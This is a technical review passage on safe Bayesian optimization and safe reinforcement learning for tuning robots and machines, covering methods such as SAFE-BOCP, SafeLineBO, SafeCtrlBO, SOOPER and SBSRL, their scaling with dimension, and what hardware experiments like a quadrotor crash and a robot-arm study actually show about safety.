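In a search for new drugs, a company may accept that a few of the molecules it tries will have side effects. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use this example to motivate a weaker guarantee. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, limits the share of unsafe trials in a run of $T$ trials:

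$$\frac{\text{number of unsafe trials}}{T} \le \alpha,$$

where the user picks $\alpha$. This holds for any constraint function, however rough, if the safety readings have no noise. With noisy readings, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the user knows a limit on how often the noise makes a trial look much safer than it was.

Such a guarantee needs no smoothness assumption, because even a crude strategy can meet it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50 trials, the learner may fail five times, so it could try anything until the fifth failure and then repeat the safe seed for the rest of the run. SAFE-BOCP meets the guarantee more sensibly with online conformal prediction, which uses feedback on past predictions to adjust later error bars. It adds a safety margin when readings are noisy.

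By the same reasoning, setting $\alpha = 0.01$ with 50 trials allows no failures, so the learner could only repeat the seed. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer the guarantee for any target rate above zero. It is useful for screening molecules in cheap laboratory tests, but not for a physician who cannot accept a single failure. It also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be.

### Learning from earlier machines

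In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss and colleagues (2022) learned the GP's prior from data on related tasks and tested this approach on a high-precision motion system. A manufacturer that has tuned many similar machines has evidence about how quickly their safety measures change, which a new machine cannot provide before its first trial. Zhang and colleagues point out that the approach has no formal safety guarantee and needs additional data from similar problems.

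Suppose a manufacturer knew the norms of $n$ earlier machines, and the new machine came from the same production process. The chance that its norm exceeds the largest earlier one is at most $1/(n+1)$. The largest norm among 19 earlier machines would therefore bound the new one with at least 95% probability, and the largest among 99 would do so with at least 99%. This approach would use real functions in place of the random-function method's invented ones. But the manufacturer would need good measurements of the earlier functions, including in their unsafe regions, and a new motor or supplier could invalidate the comparison.

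### What the engineer still has to know

The methods that forbid failures all require prior knowledge about the function. SAFE-BOCP does without it only because it allows some failures.

Replacing an assumption helps if the new one is easier to judge. LoSBO's usually is, because control engineers already work with limits on slopes and noise. The gain from the random-function method is less clear. Choosing 500 bumps with heights up to 1 is no more natural than choosing $B = 13$, although the method can lower its estimate as data accumulate. Dense measurements determine the norm well, but only for functions that are already safe to evaluate everywhere. Data from earlier machines are the most direct source of knowledge, but few engineers have them.

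All the methods in the table need a safe seed to explore a real machine. All but the version with a drift limit also assume that the function stays the same.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a rigorous multiplier | Kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, sub-Gaussian noise level | All trials safe with probability $1-\delta$ | A norm above $B$, a wrong kernel, a steeper function |
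| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, hard noise limit | All trials safe | A steeper function, one reading that is too high by more than $E$ |
| LoSBO with a drift limit | The same, plus a limit on change per trial | All trials safe while certificates last | An abrupt change |
| Norm from random functions | Kernel, noise level, a realistic generator of functions | All trials safe with probability $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, with confidence $1-\kappa$ | A function more complex than the generator suggests |
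| Norm from dense measurements | Kernel, extra smoothness, exact and safe access everywhere | Correct norm in the limit, none for a finite grid | Features narrower than the grid |
| Scenario programming | Kernel, norm, a noise distribution to sample from | All trials safe with probability $1-\nu$, with confidence $1-\kappa$ | A wrong norm or noise distribution |
| SAFE-BOCP | With noisy readings, a limit on the noise tail | At most a share $\alpha$ of trials unsafe | Noise with a heavier tail than assumed |
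| Meta-learned prior | Data from similar tasks | No formal guarantee | A new task unlike the earlier ones |

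## What happens as the dimension grows

Even an engineer who knows the right kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constant may have too many variables. A motor drive can have six gains to tune together, and a drone has at least six state variables, while most of the examples so far had one or two. Extra variables cause four separate problems: a grid takes longer to check, covering the space takes more measurements, the confidence intervals widen, and the additional data takes more computation. Solving one often leaves the others unchanged.

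### Four costs

The Lyapunov test of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires $v$ to fall by more than $L_{\Delta v}\tau$ at every grid point, where $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. If $L_{\Delta v} = 8$ and the smallest certified decrease is 0.01, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00125. The test measures distance in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences in each variable. In $n$ dimensions, the corner of a cell with side $s$ is therefore $ns/2$ from the grid point at its centre, so $s$ can be at most $2\tau/n$. If every state variable runs from −1 to 1, the grid needs at least $800n$ cells along each axis, or $(800n)^n$ in total.

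| State variables | Cells | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | Under a microsecond |
| 2 | 2.6 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 3 | 14 billion | 14 seconds |
| 4 | $10^{14}$ | 29 hours |
| 6 | $10^{22}$ | Almost 400,000 years |

Increasing the margin to 0.1 would cut the last figure to about five months. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can save much more time. None of these checks requires an experiment, so a faster computer also helps.

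Measurements are harder to save. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, give a number of trials that is enough to learn a safety function everywhere in a box-shaped region:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{D} \left\lceil \frac{\sigma_f\sqrt{D}\,W_j}{\ell_j\,\varepsilon_\sigma} \right\rceil.$$

Here $D$ is the number of parameters, $W_j$ is the width of the region in direction $j$, $\ell_j$ is the lengthscale in that direction, $\sigma_f$ is the size of the function's prior variation, and $\varepsilon_\sigma$ is the standard deviation allowed at the end. For a region two lengthscales wide in every direction, with $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\varepsilon_\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives 36 trials for two parameters and a million for six. A learner may find a good setting much sooner by following a narrow path to it, but proving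 that no better setting exists elsewhere in the region requires some information about the whole region.

Confidence intervals widen with dimension because a function of more variables has more independent features to learn. In one dimension, a cube with sides four lengthscales long is an interval with two ends, but in six dimensions it has 64 corners, and readings at different corners are almost uncorrelated. With a noise variance of 0.01, each reading contributes 2.31 nats, so the information gain for 64 trials is at least 148. The rescaled multiplier from the earlier comparison is then at least 18.4 for $B = 1$, compared with 5.2 for a gain of 5. A learner that stays in a small part of the cube can get narrower intervals from the bound of Fiedler and colleagues, which depends only on the points measured.

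Larger problems also need more data, which makes exact GP computation slow and can exhaust memory. The kernel matrix for 200,000 measurements has 40 billion entries and takes up 320 gigabytes in double precision.

### Searching along lines

SafeOpt has to examine a whole grid, which is already difficult with more than three parameters according to Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. Their algorithm, LineBO, searches one line at a time:

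1. Choose a direction, for example at random, and draw a line through the best setting found so far.
2. Run Bayesian optimization on this line until it finds a point within $\varepsilon$ of the line's best value.
3. Move to that point and choose a new direction.

The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. A line with a thousand candidates takes a thousand checks, whether the machine has two parameters or 40. A single GP covers the whole space, so readings from earlier lines narrow the confidence intervals on later ones. SafeOpt's safety proof carries over because these intervals hold everywhere at once, including on any line the algorithm chooses.

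SafeLineBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. Suppose the safe set is shaped like a U, with the seed at the top of one arm and the best setting at the top of the other. SafeOpt can expand down one arm and up the other. SafeLineBO always starts from the best point so far, and the straight line from there to the optimum crosses the unsafe gap. If the values get worse on the way down, SafeLineBO never leaves the first arm. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to matter little when the region around the optimum is safe.

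LineBO's convergence theorems do not account for safety constraints, and they give two very different rates. After $K$ random lines, the error anywhere in the domain shrinks roughly as $(1/K)^{2/(d_e-1)}$, down to a limit set by $\varepsilon$. The effective dimension $d_e$ counts only the directions in which the function varies. Halving the error takes four times as many lines if $d_e = 5$, but about 740,000 times as many if $d_e = 40$. Convergence is much faster once the search has reached a bowl-shaped region around an optimum. For a perfectly round bowl in 40 dimensions, the expected error halves about every 28 lines. With many parameters, LineBO is therefore mainly useful for improving a setting that is already close to an optimum.

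Kirschner and colleagues developed the method for the Swiss Free Electron Laser (SwissFEL), which accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Operators have to retune it often. Each measurement takes less than a second, so a run can include hundreds of trials. Machine experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters for the tests. In a direct comparison with ordinary LineBO, SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above its lower limit. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was already higher than at the experts' previous setting.

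The laser tests provide little evidence about protecting the machine. The team also wanted to limit electron losses but could not use the loss monitors for technical reasons, so the safety limit was a minimum on pulse energy, which was also the quantity to maximize. The abstract reports tuning up to 40 parameters under safety constraints, but the evidence for 40 is a single successful run, which the paper labels LineBO, without the name of the safe version.

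### Assuming that parameters act separately

SafeCtrlBO, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, keeps the whole space and changes the kernel. The simplest version is a first-order additive kernel, a sum of kernels that each depend on one parameter:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{j=1}^{D} k_j(x_j, x_j').$$

An additive kernel models the unknown function as a sum of functions of one variable. Suppose a controller has six gains and the engineer changes one of them by three lengthscales. An ordinary squared exponential kernel gives the function's values at the old and new settings a correlation of 0.01. With six equally weighted terms, the additive kernel gives 0.84, because five of the six gains have stayed the same. One measurement therefore narrows the confidence intervals at many distant settings.

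This can save many trials. In the six-parameter example that needed a million, if the learner instead takes exact readings at ten points along each axis through the seed, 55 in all, it can predict the function anywhere to the same accuracy by adding up the changes along the six axes. The formula that gives a million trials also covers the first-order kernel, so it does not reflect this saving. The theorem for the optimization stage does reflect it, because its information gain depends on how many parameters interact in each term rather than on the total number of parameters.

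The risk is that the parameters interact in a way the kernel rules out. Suppose a safety measure is $1 - 2xy$ for two gains $x$ and $y$, with the threshold at 0. Readings at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are all 1. A first-order model therefore predicts 1 at $(1,1)$, but the true value is −1, which is below the threshold. This failure is realistic because two gains that are harmless separately can easily make a controller unstable together.

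The engineer can add products of the one-parameter kernels to allow for interactions between parameters. With six gains, there are 15 pairs, or 63 terms if the kernel includes every order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that including all the terms weakens the theoretical advantage and slows the computation. SafeCtrlBO therefore also simplifies the search for expanders. It measures the most uncertain point near the edge of the certified set, where a lower bound is close to its threshold. In general this is only a heuristic for expansion, but it doesn't affect safety because the point is still certified.

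SafeCtrlBO had no unsafe trial in 100 runs of 200 trials each on simulated functions of six and ten variables. The team had chosen the GP settings by hand. They then tuned the six gains of an electric motor's speed controller, running each method five times for 100 trials. SafeCtrlBO raised the performance score from 11.7 to 28.8. The next best method, a version of StageOpt that replaces the grid with a particle swarm, reached 23.7.

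SafeCtrlBO also violated its thresholds 39 times in those 500 trials. Most of these trials only had a slow response or too much overshoot, and the paper reports no violation of the limit on signal energy, which protects the hardware. But the algorithm treated all of these thresholds as safety constraints, and the theory doesn't distinguish mild violations from serious ones. Noise in the readings may explain some violations, but the rest suggest that the error bars were too narrow. The motor experiment used all six orders of interaction, so it doesn't show whether a simpler additive kernel would have been safe.

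### Local search without a grid

Fiedler and colleagues' LoS-GP-UCB removes the grid without restricting the search to lines or the kernel to separate terms. It extends LoSBO, which relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a noise limit $E$, to problems with moderately many parameters. After a reading $y$, the algorithm certifies as safe every point within a distance of $(y - E - h)/L$ from where the reading was taken. The certified set is a union of balls, so a computer can store it as a list of centres and radii. LoS-GP-UCB uses a continuous optimizer to search these balls for the highest upper confidence bound. If the optimizer misses the best point, the next trial is less useful but just as safe.

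The number of parameters still matters because $L$ can grow with it. Suppose each parameter alone can change the function at a rate of at most 1. Moving ten parameters together can then change it at a rate of up to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With a reading of 1, $E = 0.1$ and $h = 0$, the radius of the certified ball shrinks from 0.9 to 0.28. If the readings stay this high, the learner can still travel a distance of 1 in four trials, but it learns almost nothing about the settings on either side of its path. Like Safe-UCB, it can also get stuck because it doesn't seek out expanders.

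### A faster GP with valid error bars

None of these methods reduces the computation a GP requires once there are thousands of measurements. Many faster approximations exist, but a safety proof needs error bars that hold at every point simultaneously. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) derives such error bars for an approximation built from sines and cosines.

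One method represents the unknown function $g$ as a weighted sum of $M$ waves with fixed frequencies. It gives low frequencies more prior weight than high ones and leaves out frequencies above a chosen limit. Learning $g$ then only requires estimating $M$ weights. After $N$ measurements, adding another takes time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $N^2$, and a prediction takes time proportional to $M$ instead of $N$.

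The approximation makes an error because it can't represent the missing frequencies. If $Pg$ is the part of $g$ that the chosen waves can represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|g(z) - \mu_N(z)| \le |g(z) - Pg(z)| + \beta_N\,\sigma_N(z)$$

at all points $z$ and for every number of measurements $N$. The first term on the right covers the missing waves at $z$ itself. The multiplier $\beta_N$ contains a further term for their effect on the measurements. Jagdt and colleagues bound both terms for a close relative of the squared exponential kernel, using the norm bound $B$ and the total weight of the missing frequencies. An engineer can make them as small as desired by including more waves, but still has to supply $B$.

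The team used these error bars in SafeMPC, the planning method of Koller and colleagues, on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and one input. SafeMPC kept the pendulum within its constraints and gathered about as much information as it did with an exact GP. Computing time hardly changed as the data set grew, whereas the exact GP got slower.

The method can handle many measurements but not many variables. If it keeps all frequencies within ten grid steps of zero, it needs 21 features in one dimension, about 4,200 in three and about 5 million in six. An exact GP would be faster in six dimensions unless the learner had millions of measurements.

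### Policies with thousands of weights

A neural network policy can have thousands of weights, far too many for a GP that takes those weights as inputs. Three recent algorithms avoid this by learning a model of the system's dynamics, as the GP planning methods do, and using it to predict how safe a policy would be. The GP's inputs are then only the states and actions, however large the policy is.

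The algorithms also use a weaker definition of safety. Each step has a cost $c$, and a policy $\pi$ is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

If a crash costs 1, ends the episode and is the only source of cost, then with $d = 0.1$ a policy may crash in one episode out of ten. The theorems guarantee that, with high probability, *every policy tried* stays within the budget on average, but a single episode can still exceed it.

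*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. It adds any policy close enough to a safe one whose expected cost is low under every dynamics model that fits the data. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy expected to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. It then maximizes the reward. For GP dynamics with a bounded RKHS norm, Gaussian noise and suitable Lipschitz constants, the theorem guarantees safety in every episode and a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The number of episodes in that guarantee grows with the sixth power of the episode length.

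The tested version replaces the search for the worst plausible dynamics with heuristic penalties for uncertainty. For tasks with camera images, it also replaces the GP with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. A newly initialized network contains no information about safety, so As and colleagues let the learner collect data for 200,000 steps before they started counting violations. This would be acceptable in a simulator or under close supervision, but it does not meet the requirement that the first trial be safe.

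*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the cautious one could still take over and keep the episode's total safety cost within a budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 4. If the proposed action followed by the cautious policy would add at most 5, SOOPER allows the action. If it could add 7, the cautious policy takes over. The new policy trains in a learned simulation where each takeover ends the episode, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can earn more reward by continuing safely.

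SOOPER's safety theorem again assumes GP-style regularity of the dynamics, along with a cautious policy that really is safe. A second theorem limits the total reward lost during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not. To bound the future cost, SOOPER adds a penalty for model uncertainty at each step, equal to the norm of the standard deviations in the next state times

$$\bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

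Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the confidence multiplier, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar{C}$ is an upper bound on the cost of a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is $14{,}850\,\bar{C}$. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 15 times the highest possible cost to every step, so a learner using this value would almost never leave the cautious policy. All the experiments use neural network ensembles, to which the norm bound doesn't apply.

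*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search for the worst dynamics by drawing $M$ random dynamics functions from the GP, as SageDynX does. Its algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget under all of them. If one of the functions is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is safe on the real system too. SBSRL also requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, and it maximizes the reward among policies that meet both requirements. Exploration ends when no safe policy can gather that much information. The theorems guarantee safety in every episode and a near-optimal final policy, both with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

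The guarantee depends on drawing enough functions. For $n$ state variables, the required number is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\left(1 - e^{-n\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)},$$

where $\zeta$ is how close the best sample must be, and $\phi$ is a positive number that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. Even if $\phi$ were zero, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would require about 24,000 functions for two state variables and 200 million for four. With $B = 20$, the norm bound that Jagdt and colleagues used for their pendulum, two state variables would require more than $10^{174}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice. In their neural network version, the members of an ensemble take the place of the random functions. Nothing guarantees that one of them is close to the true dynamics, and since they learn from similar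 data, they may all be wrong in the same way.

| Algorithm and model | Test | What the learner observes | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, GP | Simulated pendulum and pole on a cart | 2 and 4 state variables | No cost in ten episodes |
| ActSafe, ensemble | Simulated robot navigation | Camera images | Far fewer violations than other methods, but not zero |
| SOOPER, ensemble | Simulated pole on a cart | Three 64 × 64 images | Average cost within the budget |
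| SOOPER, ensemble | Real model race car | Motion measurements | Cost within the budget in five runs |
| SBSRL, GP | Simulated pendulum and pole on a cart | 2 and 4 state variables | Cost within the budget in five runs |
| SBSRL, ensemble | Real model race car | 45 numbers | Cost within the budget in three runs |

The safety methods faced easier problems than the input sizes suggest. Three images of 64 × 64 pixels contain 12,288 values, but SOOPER's dynamics model used a much shorter description from a pretrained image network. The 45 numbers in SBSRL's race car test included five past measurements to help the model allow for delays. SBSRL began with recorded drives of the real car, and SOOPER with a policy from a physics simulator. Both cars improved on their initial policies, and SOOPER's roughly doubled its reward.

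In the GP tests, versions of ActSafe and SBSRL that relied on the model's mean prediction broke the safety limit. On the race car, the corresponding version of SBSRL had higher constraint costs. Accounting for uncertainty therefore improved safety in practice, even where the theorem didn't apply. But three or five successful runs can't show that failures are rare. If one run in five were unsafe, three runs would still all be safe about half the time.

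### How far the proofs reach

The pendulum experiment of Jagdt and colleagues comes closest to a test under the conditions the proof requires. It used the rigorous multiplier and had three inputs, two for the state and one for the action. But the team estimated $B$ from noise-free samples of the model error, fitted the kernel to the initial data, and took the terminal set as given. A learner on a real machine would have to get all three some other way.

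In the experiments with more variables, the learner still acted only when a pessimistic estimate allowed it, as in the proof, but each team replaced at least one quantity in the theorem with a hand-set value, a heuristic or a neural network. The experiments with GPs include the pole on a cart with four state variables, the motor with six gains and the simulated functions of ten variables. Those with ensembles include the race car and the tasks with images.

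Increasing the dimension affects the safety proofs less than the exploration proofs. SafeLineBO and LoS-GP-UCB are safe with any number of parameters if their constants are right, since each trial needs only its own certificate. To guarantee finding the best reachable setting, they would also have to search the space around their paths, which takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the dimension. An engineer with 40 parameters can therefore reasonably hope to improve a safe setting without leaving the safe region, but can't expect a proof that a much better one doesn't exist.

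## Experiments on robots and other hardware

Most engineers who tune real machines with Bayesian optimization don't use a safe method. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware papers and listed 16 under safe exploration, while 57 use plain Bayesian optimization. Ten have constraints that the optimizer may violate during the search. The count of 16 is slightly too low because it leaves out GoSafeOpt's tests on a robot arm and a study of car steering by Menn and colleagues, which the review discusses elsewhere. Stenger and colleagues don't claim that their literature search was exhaustive.

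Safe methods seem to be most common in industry, where they account for five of the 11 papers in the review's tables, compared with six of the 26 on laboratory demonstrators and two of the 28 on locomotion. None of the 17 medical papers is listed under safe exploration, but the review leaves out the study in which StageOpt helped to improve a patient's grip.

The vast majority of the reviewed papers tune fewer than ten parameters, so the laser, with up to 40, is an exception. Stenger and colleagues also say that researchers mainly use laboratory demonstrators to show that a new method works on hardware in principle. One successful run can show that, but measuring how often the method fails takes many runs.

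### A drone that crashed after a change of safety measure

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe their first quadrotor study as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and the task was to move one metre to the side. The algorithm tuned two gains, one for the reaction to position error and one for damping. Each trial lasted five seconds. The score penalized position error, speed, tilt, rotation and large control inputs, and a trial counted as unsafe if its score was significantly worse than that of the starting controller. (The printed formula would make the starting controller itself unsafe, so it probably contains a slip.)

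The starting gains gave poor but stable flight. The team fixed a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$, a multiplier of 2 and a lengthscale of 0.05, which is short compared with the search range of 0.7 for each gain. In 30 trials the algorithm tried no unsafe setting, and it ended with a fast, smooth response. The paper shows the improvement in plots of the flights but does not quantify it.

The search range deliberately included gains that were sure to crash the drone. According to the paper, ordinary GP-UCB would have tried such a setting first, because the model was most uncertain there. An engineer would normally exclude these gains in advance, but the comparison shows that the safety rule prevented a crash.

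The later study with several constraints used the same drone with a nonlinear controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues again tuned two parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone tries to reach its target, and a damping ratio. This time they scored performance by tracking error alone, and at first they also used it as the only safety measure. A more aggressive controller reaches the target sooner, so it tends to have a smaller tracking error. Starting from a time constant of 0.9, the algorithm eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. But aggressive control also amplifies measurement noise, and the drone had its first serious crash, after which the team ended the run.

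The drone crashed mainly because of the choice of safety measure. In the first study, the score included the control inputs, so it got worse as the gains rose too far. The tracking error stayed low until the drone crashed, then jumped. A GP with a smooth kernel can't predict a jump like that from the low readings before it. A different multiplier might have delayed the crash, but tracking error would still have been the wrong safety measure.

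The team then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, since a drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. The manoeuvre itself needs about 0.4, leaving a margin of only 0.1. With this second constraint, the algorithm avoided the dangerous time constants and tried more damping instead, which allowed a slightly faster response. The paper reports no violations.

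In another test, the drone flew a circle with a one-metre radius at 1 m/s. A setting was unsafe if the root-mean-square tracking error exceeded 0.2 m or the angular velocity exceeded the same limit as before. The starting controller flew too small a circle because it lagged behind its reference. The tuned controller followed the circle much more closely, and the algorithm again tried no unsafe setting.

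The team then treated speed as a context. They always picked the highest speed at which they could already certify some setting as safe using data from slower flights, and so reached 1.8 m/s. The best settings at that speed were less aggressive than those at 1 m/s.

### A robot arm beside a wall

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to follow a path close to a wall, and safety depended on the distance between its end and the wall. The algorithm tuned three gains, one for each direction in space, expressed as multiples of the manufacturer's values. Each gain could range from 0 to 1.2 and started at 0.6.

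GoSafeOpt and a version of SafeOpt that searches with a particle swarm each completed three runs of 50 trials without violating the constraint. GoSafeOpt found the better controller, which had gains of 1.2 in two directions and tracked the path more accurately than the manufacturer's. Since 1.2 was the highest value allowed, larger gains might have done better. The team could not prove that the safe settings formed separate regions, as those in the simulation did, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from crossing an unsafe gap or from searching more widely.

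During one trial, an uncertified setting drove the arm towards the wall, and GoSafeOpt switched to a recorded backup that moved it away. The trial is evidence that the backup works on a real machine, which a run without interventions would not have tested.

The team used a simulator to find a range for the kernel parameters, the multiplier and the distances in the backup test. They then kept the multiplier fixed and adjusted the other settings in preliminary controlled experiments on the arm. Repeating the result on another arm would require a similar simulator or a safe way to run those experiments.

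### Other machines

In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned four gains of an industrial positioning stage, with limits on position error and vibration. They used a version of SafeOpt that searches without a grid. After 100 trials, the average error was less than half that of the stage's built-in automatic tuner, but the method took 37 minutes and the tuner took two. With a grid, SafeOpt eventually took 20 minutes per trial, nearly all of it computing time, and the team stopped it after 50 trials. The hardware results show good tuning, but they aren't evidence of safety because they don't include how often the limits were violated.

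| Experiment | Tuned parameters | What counted as unsafe | Kernel and multiplier | Trials | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, linear controller | 2 | Score well below the start's | Matérn ($\nu = 3/2$), 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Drone, nonlinear controller | 2 | Large tracking error | Matérn ($\nu = 3/2$) | Not stated | A serious crash |
| Same, with a second limit | 2 | Large tracking error or fast rotation | Matérn ($\nu = 3/2$) | Not stated | None reported |
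| Drone, circle at 1 m/s | 2 | Tracking error above 0.2 m or fast rotation | Matérn ($\nu = 3/2$) | Not stated | 0 |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt | 3 | Too close to the wall | Multiplier 4 | 3 runs of 50 | 0 |
| Positioning stage | 4 | Large position error or vibration | Squared exponential, 3 | 100 | Not stated |

Stenger and colleagues describe similar choices in other hardware studies. GoSafe, the predecessor of GoSafeOpt, was tested on a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally. The experiment used a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales and a multiplier of 3. König and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 to tune a rotational drive, and Widmer and colleagues tuned a legged robot's model predictive controller. Both of these studies included a context and certified settings only for the current context, as the drone study did with its changing speed.

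Menn and colleagues used a Lipschitz-only method to tune a car's steering controller. The review counts this among the few cases with a practical benefit outside the laboratory, because the method reduces the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle. More recent studies, from 2025, applied safe exploration to a miniature race car and to precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The work on motion systems combines safe exploration with a model that changes over time.

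Learned dynamics models have been tested less often on hardware. SOOPER and SBSRL used neural network ensembles instead of GPs to drive their model race cars, and the pendulums in the Lyapunov experiments were all simulated. Most of the hardware evidence therefore comes from tuning a few controller parameters, where every trial can start again from the same state.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only those failure rates that would have produced it less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still compatible with it is

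$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 trials this is 9.5%. The approximation $3/n$ gives 10%. The table applies the formula to three of the clean records, counting first trials and then whole runs.

| Clean record | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 drone trials | 9.5% per trial |
| 150 trials on the robot arm | 2.0% per trial |
| 564 gripping trials with one patient | 0.5% per trial |
| 3 runs on the robot arm | 63% per run |
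| 1 run on the drone | 95% per run |

The safety theorems bound the probability of a failure anywhere in a run, so only the last two rows can be compared with $\delta$. A single run without a failure is almost no evidence that at most 5% of runs would contain one.

SafeCtrlBO had 39 violations in 500 motor trials (7.8%), so the rates in the upper rows are realistic. A method with that failure rate would still complete 30 independent trials without a violation about 9% of the time.

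The trials within a run aren't independent, though. A safe learner starts close to its seed and later repeats or slightly changes its best settings. These trials carry little risk, so they are a weak test of the certification rule. If 20 of the 30 drone trials had been low-risk, only ten would have tested the rule much, and the highest failure rate compatible with those ten would be 26%.

The errors in the 30 lower bounds are also connected, because all the bounds come from one kernel with one lengthscale. If the lengthscale is too long, many of the bounds are too high at once, and one lucky early reading can affect everything that follows. Thirty trials on one machine therefore provide less information about the method than one trial on each of 30 machines.

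A few runs without an unsafe trial can be misleading. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, almost 29% of runs on the worst function with a multiplier of 2 had an unsafe trial. A machine described by that function would still complete one run safely 71% of the time, and three in a row 36% of the time, giving its owner no reason to suspect a problem.

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. If all 30 drone trials had barely passed, each with the 2.3% chance of failure that a multiplier of 2 allows under a correct GP, and their errors had been independent, the chance of at least one failure would have been 50%. Most trials have a larger margin, but the risk still accumulates, so a method can do well in a short demonstration and be unsuitable for a long campaign.

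A team could properly test the run-level guarantee on some machines. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs contain a failure, it would need 59 runs without a failure. For the first drone experiment, this means 1,770 five-second flights, or about two and a half hours in the air, plus the time to reset the drone and charge its batteries. For a limit of 0.1%, the team would need 2,995 runs without a failure. The result would apply only to that drone with that start and those settings, because another machine may have a rougher response.

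A record without failures is also stronger evidence for a method's safety if a less careful method would have failed. In the first drone study, GP-UCB would have started with an unstable controller. On the real robot arm, the only comparison was with another safe algorithm, and neither had a failure. Constrained expected improvement had many unsafe trials in a similar simulated task, which suggests that failure was a real risk on the arm. But neither the drone nor the arm study tested a simple alternative on hardware, such as changing one gain in small steps and going back when the score gets worse. Such a search might also have avoided failures, in which case the GP would have contributed more to efficiency than to safety.

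### Stops, supervision and missing failures

A good safety record can also come from the people and equipment around the algorithm. Stenger and colleagues mention that operators or automatic safety functions may abort an experiment when they detect dangerous behaviour. Suppose a machine starts to shake dangerously in two of 30 trials, and the operator stops it each time just before it exceeds the limit. The log shows no violations, although the failure rate would have been 6.7% without the operator. If the team discards the aborted trials as invalid, the log shows 28 clean trials, and readers can't tell that anything went wrong.

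GoSafeOpt includes a monitor that stops a trial when it detects danger, and the method's safety theorem covers these stops under stated conditions. On the robot arm, the monitor checked for danger 100 times a second, so the lack of safety failures reflects the learner and the monitor together. Using a monitor is a good way to protect a robot, but the result doesn't show that every setting the learner tried would have been safe without the monitor.

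On the drone, the tuned controller only set the desired tilt angles, which a proprietary on-board controller then carried out. Separate controllers kept the height and heading steady. These additional controllers probably made many settings safer than they would otherwise have been, though they did not prevent the crash. Human intervention is less likely to have helped, because Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the experiments could run continuously without it.

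People can also make a run safer before it begins by choosing the range of settings, the lengthscales and the limits, often after watching the machine for weeks. The preparatory experiments on the robot arm are an example. This is sensible engineering, but a newcomer who takes only the algorithm from the paper will not get the same protection. Stenger and colleagues warn about a related problem in benchmarks, where information from the final test cases can influence the researchers' choice of settings. On hardware, this is hard to avoid if the team has only one machine.

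Unpublished runs can also make failures look rarer than they are. If 20 teams each tune a machine, six have an unsafe trial, and four of those six don't publish, readers see two failures in 16 studies, or 12.5%, when the true rate was 30%. A review of published papers can't correct for this because it has no list of the abandoned attempts.

Some teams publish their failures, including the drone crash, the race-car violations caused by wrongly set GP hyperparameters, and the 39 violations on the motor. Teams that report no failures have therefore not necessarily left any out. But the drone crash was useful to report because a later version worked, whereas a team whose only result is a damaged robot has less to write about.

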